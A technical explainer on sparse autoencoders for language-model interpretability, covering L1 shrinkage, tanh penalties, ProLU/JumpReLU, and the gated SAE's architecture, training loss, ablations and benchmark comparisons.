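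The fine-tuned SAEs also provided a test of the one-latent formula. If every latent loses a constant amount, weak latents should need a larger scale than strong ones, and frequency should not matter. At layer 5, the learned scales did fall with the logarithm of activation strength (correlation −0.71). But they also rose with the logarithm of frequency (correlation 0.79), and this relationship persisted after controlling for strength.

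Wright and Sharkey discuss how frequency might affect shrinkage through regression dilution, in which noise in a regression's input lowers the learned coefficient. Rare latents may be noisier because more of their activations come from interference by similar directions. However, this effect arises in the encoder, where their method could not correct it, so they had expected no correlation between frequency and the learned scales. The formula for an isolated latent is therefore only part of the explanation for shrinkage in a trained SAE.

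### A penalty that levels off

Another option is to change the penalty so that it stops pushing once a latent is clearly active. Jermyn, Templeton and colleagues tried this in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes from February of that year. They replaced the L1 term for each latent with

(A/B) tanh(B f)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises steeply from 0 and then levels off at 1. When a latent is on the edge of activating, the slope of the penalty is A, which corresponds to λ in the L1 penalty. The slope then falls towards zero as the activation grows. If A and B are both 1, the slope is 0.42 at an activation of 1 and 0.01 at an activation of 3. A true strength of 3 would come out at about 2.995, compared with 2.5 under an L1 penalty with λ = 1. Every strongly active latent adds nearly the same amount, A/B, to the penalty, so the total is closer to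 a count of active latents.

The new penalty gave a Pareto improvement on L0 and loss recovered, "often by a wide margin", but the latents were much harder to interpret. The team traced this to more latents that were active very often, the most frequent on more than 10% of inputs. Varying A and B over a wide range did not help, and neither did several small changes to the architecture.

Anthropic had no good explanation for the frequent latents. One idea was that L1 keeps latents rare because it continues to penalise strong activations. The simplest version of this idea implies that a large enough tanh penalty would also eliminate the frequent latents, but it did not. Anthropic put the method aside and welcomed Wright and Sharkey's fine-tuning as a more promising direction. The notes give no figures for the comparison, and Anthropic asked readers to treat them like preliminary results shared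 at a lab meeting. Still, they show that a design can perform better on the frontier and produce a less useful dictionary.

### ProLU

Glen Taggart changed the activation function instead. He published *ProLU* on 23 April 2024, two days before the gated SAE's developers announced their work on the same forum.

He started with the encoder bias. A baseline latent needs a negative bias to filter out weak interference, but the bias also lowers every activation that gets through. Larger encoder weights can compensate, but only at one feature strength. For example, a latent that computes 1.5a − 0.5 for a feature of strength a is correct at a = 1, but gives 0.25 at a = 0.5 and 4 at a = 3.

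ProLU, short for proportional ReLU, uses the bias only to decide whether the latent is active. If m is the product of the encoder row with the centred input and b is the bias, then

ProLU(m, b) = m if m + b > 0 and m > 0, and 0 otherwise

With b = −0.5, m = 0.4 gives 0 and m = 3 gives 3. Other SAE papers call this function JumpReLU. Krueger pointed out in a comment that the zero-bias autoencoders of Konda, Memisevic and Krueger, first posted in 2014, were a precursor. Taggart added a separate threshold for each latent and a way to learn these thresholds.

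The threshold is hard to learn because the gradient with respect to b is zero almost everywhere, the same problem that makes L0 hard to minimise. Taggart replaced the true gradients with invented ones, in two versions. The simpler version copies ReLU and uses a slope of 1 for b whenever the latent is active. The other is based on writing ProLU as ReLU(m) × step(m + b), where the step function is 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise. It applies the product rule but uses the step function in place of its own derivative, which is a kind of straight-through estimator. For an active latent, this gives a slope of m for b and 1 + m for m.

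In Taggart's experiments on GPT-2, ProLU SAEs achieved a Pareto improvement over ReLU SAEs trained with the L1 penalty. They also improved on ReLU SAEs trained with a penalty on the square roots of the activations, which, like a tanh penalty, pushes strong latents down less. But Taggart doubted his own explanation. He had found the second set of gradients by experiment and justified them afterwards. Using them for b alone, where an invented gradient is unavoidable, also did significantly worse. He suggested that the gain might come less from the function's shape than from gradients that happen to point towards a lower L0 instead of a lower L1 norm.

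One check partly supported this. If the new gradients improved L0 at the expense of the training objective, ProLU should do no better than ReLU when squared error is plotted against the L1 norm. The ReLU SAEs were on the Pareto frontier of that plot throughout, but at the less sparse end some ProLU SAEs were on it too.

ProLU also leaves the cause of shrinkage in place because, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues note, it does not address the problems of the L1 penalty. The bias no longer lowers the output, but smaller encoder weights still can. For a concept that always has strength 1, with λ = 1, the loss is again lowest when the latent's activation is 1/2.

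### Directions learned under the penalty

An L1 penalty can also distort the decoder directions. For example, suppose two concepts have perpendicular directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and often occur together at strengths of 2 and 1 or of 1 and 2. With the correct dictionary, the activations add up to 3. If the two decoder directions are tilted towards each other, to (0.95, 0.32) and (0.32, 0.95), the input (2, 1) needs activations of about 1.98 and 0.40, which add up to 2.37. The reconstruction is still perfect and both latents are still active, but the penalty is 21% lower. If the concepts seldom occur alone, training will favour the tilted directions, and rescaling the latents cannot correct them.

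The main objection to repairing an SAE after training is that the repair can remove only some of the bias. Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue that Wright and Sharkey's method has this limit because fine-tuning all the parameters without the penalty would reduce sparsity or interpretability. They tested the point by correcting only the magnitudes in trained baseline SAEs, which closed a small part of the gap to gated SAEs.

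Other evidence is less clear. In a later update, Anthropic attributed the large gains of several new training methods primarily to reducing shrinkage. In Rajamanoharan and colleagues' greedy-search test of decoder directions, gated dictionaries had a small advantage at most levels of sparsity. But the best baseline dictionary, from an SAE with an L0 of about 99, did about as well as the best gated one, from an SAE with an L0 of about 20. A weak L1 penalty may therefore do little harm to the directions, but it leaves many more latents active.

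## The gated encoder and its origin in gated linear units

Rajamanoharan and colleagues changed the encoder instead of repairing an SAE after training. They gave it separate parameters for detecting active features and estimating their magnitudes, so that training could penalise detection alone. They took the idea from the gated linear unit, a type of layer found in many language models.

### Gated linear units

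Dauphin, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks*, introduced the gated linear unit (GLU) at Facebook AI Research. It applies two linear maps to the same input and multiplies the results entry by entry:

GLU(x) = (Wx + b) ⊙ σ(Vx + c)

Here W and V are learned matrices, and b and c are learned biases. The sigmoid function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The second factor is the gate. If an entry of the first factor is 3 and the matching entry of Vx + c is 2, the gate is 0.88 and the output is 2.64. If the entry of Vx + c is −4 instead, the gate is 0.02 and the output is nearly 0.

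In their language model, x held the vectors of several neighbouring positions in the text. The gates let the model pass on the words or features that mattered for predicting the next word and suppress the others.

Dauphin and colleagues also had a reason to leave the first factor linear. When a gate is open, a change in Wx + b changes the output by nearly the same amount, so the gradient passes through the layer almost undiminished. An earlier design applied tanh to the first factor, and because tanh flattens out for large inputs, the gradient faded as layers accumulated. On a corpus of almost a billion words, with 100 hours of training for each model, the GLU reached a perplexity about 5 points lower than ReLU. Dauphin and colleagues point out that ReLU is itself a simple gate, since

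ReLU(u) = u × 1[u > 0]

where 1[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In a ReLU, the same number u is both the value and the test that decides whether the value gets through.

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, moved the GLU into the MLP layers of transformers and tried other functions in place of the sigmoid. A gated layer has three weight matrices instead of two, so he cut the number of hidden units from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the parameter count the same. After full training, the log-perplexity on held-out text was 1.677 with ReLU and 1.663 with the original GLU. The best variants, GEGLU and SwiGLU, apply smooth functions similar to ReLU in the gate and reached 1.633 and 1.636. A version with no function applied to the gate reached 1.648, better than the sigmoid version. In Dauphin and colleagues' networks, by contrast, removing the sigmoid had raised perplexity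 by about 20 points.

Shazeer offered no explanation for the gains and attributed them to "divine benevolence". Model families such as PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen later adopted SwiGLU (*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, 2026). According to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), the theoretical reasons for its success are still poorly understood.

### A gate that is either open or shut

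The gated SAE keeps the product of two maps of the same input but changes the functions applied to them. Its encoder is

π_gate(x) = W_gate (x − b_dec) + b_gate

f_gate(x) = 1[π_gate(x) > 0]

f_mag(x) = ReLU(W_mag (x − b_dec) + b_mag)

f̃(x) = f_gate(x) ⊙ f_mag(x)

The first two lines compute the gate path, which gives each latent a 1 or a 0. The third computes the magnitude path, which estimates how strong each latent would be if it were active. The product of the two paths' outputs, f̃(x), goes to the same linear decoder as in the baseline SAE.

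The gate uses a step function because its output can be exactly zero. A sigmoid's output never is, so every latent with a positive magnitude would count towards L0 and the code would not be sparse. Rohin Shah gave another reason in the forum discussion of Rajamanoharan and colleagues' announcement. The L1 penalty distorts the values in the gate path, so the SAE should use as little information from them as possible, and the step function keeps only one bit per latent.

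The ReLU on the magnitude path keeps activations from going negative, as in the baseline SAE. In Shazeer's ReGLU, the ReLU is instead the gate, and it multiplies a linear map whose output can have either sign.

An open gate passes the gradient to the magnitude path unchanged, as in a GLU. But because the gate is hard, its own weights, like ProLU's threshold, get no gradient from the reconstruction error. The auxiliary loss trains the gate's weights instead.

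### One input, step by step

Take three latents in two dimensions, with decoder directions of length 1:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.28, 0.96), d₃ = (−0.6, −0.8)

In this example, both paths use these vectors as their encoder rows, b_dec and b_mag are zero, and every entry of b_gate is −1. The input x = (2, 0) contains only the first concept, at strength 2.

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
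| Encoder row times x | 2 | 0.56 | −1.2 |
| Gate path before the step | 1 | −0.44 | −2.2 |
| Gate | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Magnitude path | 2 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Latent's activation | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Latent 2 has a positive magnitude only because its direction overlaps with that of latent 1. The gate removes latent 2, so the reconstruction is 2 × d₁ = (2, 0), which matches the input exactly.

A baseline encoder with the same rows and no bias would return (2, 0.56, 0), which activates an extra latent and gives a squared error of 0.31. Lowering every bias by 0.56 sets latent 2 to zero but also reduces latent 1 to 1.44, so the squared error is still 0.31. Lowering only latent 2's bias would fix this input, but latent 2 would then be only 1.44 when its own concept was present at strength 2.

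### Sharing the encoder weights

With M latents and activations of n entries, a baseline SAE has 2Mn + M + n parameters, nearly all of them in the encoder and decoder matrices. A second encoder matrix would add another Mn, or about 50%. To avoid this, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tie the two encoder matrices together:

(W_mag)ᵢⱼ = exp(r_mag)ᵢ × (W_gate)ᵢⱼ

Each row of W_mag is the corresponding row of W_gate multiplied by the exponential of one learned number. The exponential is always positive, so both paths use the same direction with the same sign. The gated encoder adds only the vectors r_mag and b_mag to the baseline SAE, each with M entries. With M = 131,072 latents and activations of 3,000 entries, the baseline has about 787 million parameters. Tying the weights reduces the number of added parameters from 393 million to 262,144. It also saves computation, because both paths share one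 matrix multiplication.

In tests on a small one-layer language model, tied SAEs did slightly better than untied ones. An untied encoder could detect a concept along one direction and measure its strength along another, for instance to avoid confusing it with a similar concept. It can also compute everything a tied encoder can, so its worse performance must arise in training. Restricting the tied encoder further by fixing r_mag at zero, so that the two paths differ only in their biases, also reduced performance slightly.

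### Why a tied gate is a JumpReLU

With tied weights, the two paths collapse into a single linear map followed by a JumpReLU, the function that Taggart reached independently under the name ProLU. Erichson, Yao and Mahoney (2019), in *JumpReLU*, had introduced it for a different purpose, to protect image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so as to cause a mistake. Their function is

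J(z) = z if z > κ, and 0 otherwise

Erichson and colleagues replaced ReLU with JumpReLU in networks that were already trained, to block weak signals, including many of those an attacker adds. In one test, using attack images designed against the ReLU version, this raised the accuracy of an already hardened classifier from 60.43% to 70.25%. They chose the threshold κ by hand after training, whereas a gated SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent.

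To derive the equivalence, consider one latent. Let w be its row of W_gate, and write u = w · (x − b_dec) and ρ = exp(r_mag). The gate is open when

u + b_gate > 0

and the magnitude path computes, before its ReLU,

z = ρu + b_mag

Since ρ is positive, multiplying the gate's condition by ρ does not change when it holds. The condition becomes ρu + ρb_gate > 0. Replacing ρu with z − b_mag and rearranging gives

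z > b_mag − ρb_gate

The latent's activation is therefore ReLU(z) if z exceeds θ and 0 otherwise, with

θ = b_mag − exp(r_mag) × b_gate

For example, if b_gate = −1, r_mag = ln 2 and b_mag = 0, the gate opens when u exceeds 1, and the magnitude is 2u. The output is 0 at u = 0.9 and 2.2 at u = 1.1. The formula gives θ = 0 − 2 × (−1) = 2, which is the height of the jump at u = 1.

If θ is zero or negative, the gate is open whenever the magnitude is positive, and the latent behaves like an ordinary ReLU. This came up on the forum when Leo Gao asked whether b_mag was necessary. Rajamanoharan replied that it was unclear what fixed value could replace it. One natural candidate, exp(r_mag) × b_gate, makes θ zero and removes the jump.

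The derivation also shows that the tied encoder has one more parameter per latent than its output requires. For example, doubling w and b_gate while subtracting ln 2 from r_mag leaves the latent's activation unchanged. After training, a user can discard the gate path and keep only W_mag, b_mag and θ. The extra parameter matters during training because the sparsity penalty applies to the size of the gate path's values.

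### What an independent threshold gains

The three-latent example shows that a bias low enough to screen out interference also lowers every true activation, which is the problem that led Taggart to ProLU. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that the alternative for a ReLU is to let the false positives through, which harms sparsity.

Neel Nanda worked through a numerical example for the gated SAE paper. Let p be the projection of an activation onto a latent's fixed encoder direction. When the concept is absent, interference makes p normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. When the concept is present, p is distributed around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each case occurs half the time. The latent should output 0 in the first case and p in the second.

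| | ReLU, threshold 0 | ReLU, threshold 1 | ReLU, threshold 1, output doubled | JumpReLU, threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent, p = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Present, p = 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Present, p = 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Present, p = 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.5 |

With a threshold of 0, the latent activates on half of all irrelevant inputs. Raising the threshold to 1 cuts this to 16% and loses only about 2% of the true activations, but a ReLU then subtracts 1 from each activation that remains. Doubling the output corrects the average but also doubles the variation around it. When the concept is present, the error is now p − 2, which is as large as if the latent always output 2. The best multiplier for this threshold is about 1.8, which lowers the mean squared error only from 0.25 to 0.20. The JumpReLU has no error on any true activation above the threshold.

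Real concepts are much rarer than this. If the concept occurred on 1% of inputs, a threshold of 1 would produce about 16 false activations for every true one. The latent would need a higher threshold, and a ReLU would subtract even more from the true activations.

Nanda offers the example to build intuition and had not tested it on a real model. The example assumes the encoder direction is fixed, but a gated SAE learns its directions too. It also assumes the exact strength of a concept matters. Nanda suspects that most concepts are essentially yes-or-no, such as whether a text is about basketball, but thinks their strength may represent the model's confidence.

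Nanda also speculates that the example may explain why the weakest activations of a baseline latent often have little to do with its concept. An L1 penalty penalizes a small false activation only slightly, so training may settle on a threshold that lets some through because this distorts the true activations less.

### The objection to the jump

Language models contain no step functions, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues raise the worry that a more expressive SAE could reconstruct activations well by finding structure that the model does not compute. Bricken and colleagues had avoided stronger dictionary-learning algorithms for a similar reason.

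Rajamanoharan and colleagues say they measured performance on held-out text and had people check whether the latents were interpretable. They found no sign of overfitting but acknowledge that they did not test whether the latents correspond to variables that affect the model's computation. Testing on held-out text cannot establish this, because a decomposition may work equally well on new text without being one the model uses.

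Tying the weights limits this concern. A tied latent activates on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, and a ReLU latent with suitable weights has the same boundary. The jump therefore changes only how strongly the latent activates and adds no new way to detect a concept. An untied latent is more flexible because it activates only where two such conditions both hold.

The jump causes a more definite problem for methods that use gradients to estimate what a latent depends on or affects. Activation patching measures this directly by changing one activation and rerunning the model, which is slow when there are many candidates. Attribution patching replaces the rerun with an estimate, the gradient multiplied by the size of the change. Integrated gradients improves that estimate by averaging the gradient at several points between the old value and the new one. Sam Marks and his co-authors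 applied integrated gradients to SAEs in 2024.

Marks questioned whether the jump was a problem for integrated gradients. He thought the error would be small if some points lay close to the jump on either side. Nanda answered that the method uses only derivatives, which do not include the jump, and Marks agreed.

For example, suppose the input z to a JumpReLU with θ = 2 rises from 0 to 3, so the output also rises from 0 to 3. The slope is 0 for the first two thirds of this range and 1 for the last third, so it averages 1/3. Integrated gradients multiplies this average by the change in z and gets 1. It would get the same answer for ReLU(z − 2), whose output does rise by 1. Adding more points does not help, because the slopes at those points do not include the jump from 0 to 2 at the threshold.

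The estimate from attribution patching depends on where the method takes the gradient. At z = 3 the slope is 1, so the estimate is 3, which is correct, but at z = 0 the slope is 0, so the estimate is 0. Marks expected the method to do badly here, though not much worse than with an ordinary ReLU, which also has a slope of 0 below its threshold.

These errors arise only when the calculation passes through an encoder. If a researcher changes a latent's activation directly, the change passes through the linear decoder and the rest of the language model, which have no jumps. The errors can occur when the researcher traces effects from one SAE to another in a later layer, because the later encoder has a jump for every latent with a positive θ.

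## How the gate is trained

The obvious way to train a gated SAE is to penalise the number of open gates:

‖x − x̂(f̃(x))‖² + λ ‖f_gate(x)‖₁

Rajamanoharan and colleagues write out a loss with an L1 penalty on f_gate(x) to explain why it fails. Every entry of f_gate(x) is 0 or 1, so its L1 norm counts the nonzero entries, and the penalty does not depend on the size of any activation. Like L0, this count has no gradient that training could use, so changing λ would make no difference.

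The reconstruction error cannot train the gate properly either, because its gradient never reaches the gate's bias, b_gate. If the two paths have separate encoder matrices, the gradient also never reaches W_gate, so the gate keeps its random initial settings. With tied weights, W_gate does change, but only because the magnitude path also uses it.

### The three-term loss

Rajamanoharan and colleagues first change the penalty. They take the gate path's pre-activations, the values that enter the step function, set the negative ones to zero, and apply the L1 norm: λ ‖ReLU(π_gate(x))‖₁. Lowering an open gate's pre-activation from 0.30 to 0.29 reduces this penalty by 0.01λ, so the gate path gets a gradient.

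With only this change, every gate would close. The penalty lowers a latent's entry of b_gate on inputs that open the latent's gate and has no effect on it for other inputs. Since no term raises that entry, it falls until the latent never activates.

The auxiliary loss supplies the opposing force. The full loss is

L(x) = ‖x − x̂(f̃(x))‖² + λ ‖ReLU(π_gate(x))‖₁ + ‖x − x̂_frozen(ReLU(π_gate(x)))‖²

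The last term decodes the rectified pre-activations as if they were latent activations and measures the error. The decoder x̂_frozen is the ordinary decoder, but this term does not update it during training. The gate path therefore has to reconstruct the input by itself, which requires positive pre-activations for latents whose directions are present.

In the pseudocode below, which uses tied weights, stop_grad returns its input unchanged but blocks gradients.

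```
centred  = x - b_dec
proj     = W_gate · centred
pre_gate = proj + b_gate
pre_mag  = exp(r_mag) * proj + b_mag

# what the SAE outputs
gate     = 1 where pre_gate > 0, otherwise 0
latents  = gate * relu(pre_mag)
x_hat    = W_dec · latents + b_dec

# used only in training
soft     = relu(pre_gate)
x_aux    = stop_grad(W_dec) · soft + stop_grad(b_dec)

loss = |x - x_hat|² + λ * sum(soft) + |x - x_aux|²
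```

### One latent again

Take a single latent with a decoder direction of length 1, an input of strength 1 along that direction, and λ = 1. Let p be the gate's pre-activation and m the output of the magnitude path. While the gate is open, the loss is

(1 − m)² + p + (1 − p)²

The terms in p are the loss of a baseline SAE, so p settles at the shrunken value of 1/2. The gate still opens, because 1/2 is positive. Only the first term contains m, and it is smallest at m = 1. If the biases are zero, the gate path's weight is 1/2 and exp(r_mag) is 2, so the magnitude path gives 2 × 1/2 = 1. The total loss is 0.75 for both SAEs, but the gated SAE outputs 1 instead of the baseline's 1/2.

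Doubling works only if the strength is always 1. If the strength a varies, the gate path does best with soft thresholding, p = ReLU(a − 1/2), which it computes with a weight of 1 and b_gate = −1/2. The magnitude path should output a itself, so r_mag and b_mag are both zero. A strength of 3 then gives a gate pre-activation of 2.5 and an output of 3. The gate path selects latents as the Lasso selects variables, and the magnitude path estimates their strengths without the penalty, much as Belloni and Chernozhukov proposed for regression. The developers, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, say that conversations about k-SVD, an older two-stage algorithm for dictionary learning, inspired part of their work.

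The penalty still determines which concepts are too weak to include. At a strength of 0.4, the gate stays shut and the squared error is 0.16. Raising b_gate from −0.5 to −0.39 would open the gate and remove this error, while adding only about 0.01 to the loss on stronger inputs. Gradient descent does not make this change, because the error drops abruptly when the gate opens and is otherwise flat with respect to b_gate. A trained gated SAE therefore may not minimize its own loss. A later design uses straight-through estimators to approximate the missing gradient.

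A similar balance holds with many latents. A latent's entry of b_gate stops moving when the auxiliary reconstruction falls short of the input along the latent's decoder direction by λ/2, averaged over the inputs that open its gate.

### Which term trains which parameter

| Parameter | Reconstruction error | L1 penalty | Auxiliary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| W_gate | only with tied weights | yes | yes |
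| b_gate | no | yes | yes |
| r_mag and b_mag | yes | no | no |
| W_dec | yes | no | no |
| b_dec | yes | through the encoder input | through the encoder input |

The decoder directions and the parameters used only in the magnitude path learn from the reconstruction error alone. When the encoder weights are tied, the sparsity penalty also affects the encoder directions. On every input that opens a latent's gate, the penalty pushes that latent's row of W_gate to respond less to the input. If the row only gets shorter, r_mag can restore its length in the magnitude path. If the row changes direction, the magnitude path has to use the new direction too. Detection is therefore only partly separate from estimation.

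The entries for b_dec come from the pseudocode of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, which differs slightly from their text. They write that freezing the decoder keeps the auxiliary loss from affecting b_dec. In the pseudocode, however, the gate path starts from x − b_dec and nothing blocks the gradient there, so both the penalty and the auxiliary loss can change b_dec. Because the decoder adds b_dec to every reconstruction, the penalty can then affect the output. They wrote the pseudocode for clarity, so their training code may differ.

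This leak should fade during training. The penalty and the auxiliary loss affect b_dec only by changing the gate path's pre-activations, which b_gate can change directly. Their combined gradient for b_dec is a weighted sum of their gradients for the entries of b_gate. Once b_gate has converged, those gradients average to zero, so the sum does too. The same argument doesn't apply to the shared encoder directions, since each input contributes to a direction's gradient in proportion to its own activation vector.

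### Is the auxiliary loss principled?

In the forum discussion of Rajamanoharan and colleagues' announcement, Sam Marks questioned why the gate is trained to reconstruct activations when it only has to decide which latents to use. He would have expected the loss to include only the reconstruction error and the penalty. He guessed that without the auxiliary loss, the pre-activations might become tiny while staying positive, and so avoid most of the penalty. But he still thought that adding a reconstruction task seemed "a pretty unprincipled way to deal with this".

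Rohin Shah answered that without the auxiliary loss, the gate path would get gradient only from the penalty, so all the gates would close. Marks's guess is partly right when the weights are tied, because shrinking a row of W_gate and raising r_mag lowers the penalty without changing the magnitudes. But the L1 penalty's gradient on b_gate stays the same however small the pre-activation is, so it would keep lowering b_gate until the gate closed.

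Marks accepted Shah's point but was still uneasy about optimising the gate path for something nobody especially wanted. Rajamanoharan defended the approach mainly on empirical grounds. Baseline SAE encoders trained with penalised reconstruction had already learned to detect active latents reasonably well, although the training shrank their activations, and the gate only needs to detect which latents are active. He thought better auxiliary tasks or entirely different losses might well exist.

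Marks also suggested a reading of the loss that makes it seem less arbitrary. If a ReLU replaces the step function, the gate path is a baseline encoder. The penalty and the auxiliary loss then make up the 2023 loss, except that the decoder is frozen, and the new part is the reconstruction error that trains the magnitude path. He credited Jannik Brinkmann with a second reading, which treats the loss as the sum of the baseline losses for two encoders, the gate path and the full gated encoder. That sum also contains a penalty on the gate's zeros and ones, but the step function removes its gradient.

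These readings explain why the auxiliary loss works. They also show that the gate can make the same mistakes as a baseline SAE about which latents should be active, such as leaving out weak concepts, because both learn detection from the same kind of penalised reconstruction.

A smooth gate would not need an auxiliary loss. Shah mentioned a sigmoid, which would let the gradient through but would not produce exact zeros. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, had tried something similar by multiplying a smoothed ReLU by a gradual cutoff. He did not think his results were so clearly better than the baseline.

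Jacob Drori asked whether the step function was needed. He proposed keeping the baseline encoder f(x) and learning a vector t with one scale per latent. One reconstruction would use f(x) with a frozen decoder, and the other would use t ⊙ f(x) with the trainable decoder. The L1 penalty would apply to f(x). For positive scales, this is a tied gated SAE with b_mag fixed at exp(r_mag) × b_gate, the value that removes the jump in the activation function.

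In the one-latent example with λ = 1, suppose f settles at a − 1/2. Multiplying f by 2 recovers a strength of 1 but turns a strength of 3 into 5, while multiplying it by 1.2 recovers 3 but turns 1 into 0.6. The gated SAE recovers both because it can also adjust the bias.

Shah called Drori's version less expressive than his team's magnitude correction for trained baseline SAEs, which learned both a scale and a shift for each latent. That correction still left most of the gap between baseline and gated SAEs. The comparison is inexact because the correction kept directions that a baseline SAE had learned under the penalty, whereas Drori's decoder would learn from the unpenalised reconstruction. Neither reported testing the proposal directly.

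### Three ablations

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by changing one at a time and redrawing the frontier. They ran these tests on the MLP neuron activations of GELU-1L, a one-layer language model that Neel Nanda released in 2022.

In one variant, Rajamanoharan and colleagues unfroze the decoder so that the auxiliary loss could train it as well, and performance fell. The auxiliary loss uses activations that the L1 penalty has shrunk, so an unfrozen decoder adapts partly to these instead of the accurate magnitudes. It may also learn directions tilted towards each other, since these let the gate path reconstruct the input at a lower penalty. The researchers take the result as support for their main idea, that the L1 penalty should affect only the parameters that detect active latents.

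The one-latent calculation suggests why fixing r_mag at zero did only slight harm. With one latent, the penalty subtracts a constant from every activation, and a difference in bias is enough to add it back. A scale helps when a latent loses a proportion of its strength, which interference from other latents might cause.

Untying the encoders slightly reduced performance, which is the most informative result about the partial separation described above. The penalty does not directly affect an untied magnitude path, so untying should have helped if the penalty's effect on shared directions were seriously harmful. One possible explanation for the decline is that an untied gate is trained only by the penalty and the auxiliary loss, while a tied gate's directions are also trained by the main reconstruction loss. No experiment tested this explanation.

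Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude that every key part of the method was necessary for strong performance. That overstates two of the three results, which were only slight declines, and all three come from one site in one very small model. None of the variants dropped the auxiliary loss or replaced it with a different task.

### The training recipe

All the gated SAEs in the 2024 study used the Adam optimiser, which scales each weight's update by a running average of its squared gradients. Adam normally also averages the gradients, which gives the updates momentum. Rajamanoharan and colleagues turned momentum off (β₁ = 0, β₂ = 0.999), following a suggestion from Anthropic, because training went slightly better without it. The learning rate was 0.0003 after an initial warm-up. They found this value by tuning the baseline SAE on GELU-1L and did not tune it separately for the gated SAEs.

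Each training step used 4,096 activation vectors. Training ran for 300,000 steps (about 1.2 billion vectors) on GELU-1L and Gemma-7B, and for 400,000 steps (about 1.6 billion vectors) on Pythia-2.8B, another open model. The loss levelled off after just over a billion vectors, earlier than the team had expected. They drew the vectors from a shuffled buffer of a million so that a step would not consist of vectors from neighbouring tokens in the same texts. Shuffling was important for Pythia-2.8B, where each text was 2,048 tokens long.

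The published values of λ are on a different scale from those in the formulas here, because Rajamanoharan and colleagues' code divides the squared error by n, the number of entries in the activation. For activations with 3,000 entries, a published λ of 0.001 corresponds to a λ of 3 in the formulas here. In the baseline runs on the two larger models, they also divided the error by a measure of the activations' average size, so a λ for a gated SAE cannot be compared with one for a baseline SAE.

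The decoder directions had length 1 throughout, as in the baseline design. The gated SAEs also needed resampling, since a latent whose gate is always shut gets no gradient from any of the three loss terms. The team followed Bricken and colleagues' procedure, but after each resampling they also cut the learning rate to a tenth of its normal value and raised it back over the next 1,000 steps.

This often worked well, but not at every site. On the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma-7B, more than 96% of latents stayed alive in nine of the ten gated SAEs listed in the study. The tenth, which had the smallest λ, kept 55% alive. For the MLP output at layer 27, no gated SAE kept more than 7% of its latents alive. Resampling also raised both L0 and loss recovered, which made it harder to compare runs with different settings.

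### What training costs

The auxiliary loss requires a second pass through the decoder. Rajamanoharan and colleagues say this adds 50% to the compute per training step, compared with a baseline SAE of the same width. This matches the forward pass, where a baseline SAE needs one large matrix product for the encoder and one for the decoder, and a tied gated SAE needs a second one for the decoder.

The frozen decoder takes less compute than the trainable one on the backward pass because its weights need no gradient. Across the forward and backward passes, the gated SAE needs seven large matrix products, 40% more than the baseline's five. This fits the paper's more cautious statement that gated SAEs take at most 1.5 times as much compute to train.

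The increase in training time is usually much smaller, because much of that time goes into running the language model to produce activations, or reading saved activations from disk, and neither depends on the SAE's design. When activations were produced during training, a run on four Google TPU chips took from about 7 hours for GELU-1L to about 47 hours for layer 27 of Gemma-7B. The auxiliary pass isn't needed after training, so a tied gated SAE takes about as much compute to run as a baseline SAE of equal width.

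### A penalty weighted by decoder length

A later version of the loss removes both the fixed length of the decoder directions and the need for resampling. It uses a penalty that Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in April 2024, which multiplies each latent's activation by the length of its decoder direction:

Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

This penalty stays the same when a decoder direction doubles in length and its latent's activation halves, so the lengths no longer need to be fixed.

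In a gated SAE, the penalty applies to the gate path, so fᵢ(x) in the penalty is the rectified pre-activation of gate i. The penalty also depends on the lengths of the decoder vectors, so its gradient reaches W_dec unless the code treats those lengths as constants. This gradient points along each decoder vector, so it can shorten the vector but not change its direction.

In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained gated SAEs with 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B, using both the original loss and the modified one. Training ran for 8 billion tokens, several times longer than in the first study. The original loss still required resampling to train effectively, but training with the weighted penalty avoided dead latents without it.

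## The 2024 comparison of gated and standard autoencoders

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared gated and baseline SAEs at 28 sites in three language models. In GELU-1L they used one site, the MLP neuron activations, the closest match to the setting of Bricken and colleagues. They also used layers 4, 12, 16, 20 and 28 of Pythia-2.8B and layers 6, 13, 20 and 27 of Gemma-7B. At each of these layers they trained SAEs on the residual stream, the MLP output and the attention output, taken before the attention block's final linear map. They varied λ for each design and site and compared the resulting frontiers on more than a million held-out tokens.

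Gated SAEs take more compute to train, so the team gave the baselines 50% more latents to compensate. At most sites the baselines had 196,608 latents and the gated SAEs had 131,072. On Pythia's residual stream most SAEs were smaller, with 49,152 latents for the baselines and 32,768 for the gated SAEs. An appendix to the paper gives these widths the wrong way round, but the results tables show that the baselines were wider, and Neel Nanda said the same in a forum comment.

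The previous section counted seven matrix products for a gated SAE and five for a baseline. Making the baseline 1.5 times as wide is equivalent to raising its count to 7.5, which slightly more than offsets the gated SAE's extra matrix products. On GELU-1L, Rajamanoharan and colleagues also trained baselines of the same width as the gated SAEs, and these fell further behind the gated SAEs than the wider baselines did.

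### Results at matched reconstruction

The gain is clearest in pairs of SAEs that recover nearly the same share of the loss. These six pairs come from the published tables, and at least 88% of the latents were live in each of the twelve SAEs.

| Site | L0, baseline | L0, gated | Loss recovered, baseline | Loss recovered, gated | γ, baseline | γ, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, layer 20, residual stream | 27.8 | 12.3 | 97.15% | 97.14% | 0.879 | 0.997 |
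| Gemma-7B, layer 20, MLP output | 56.8 | 24.4 | 87.23% | 87.81% | 0.894 | 1.004 |
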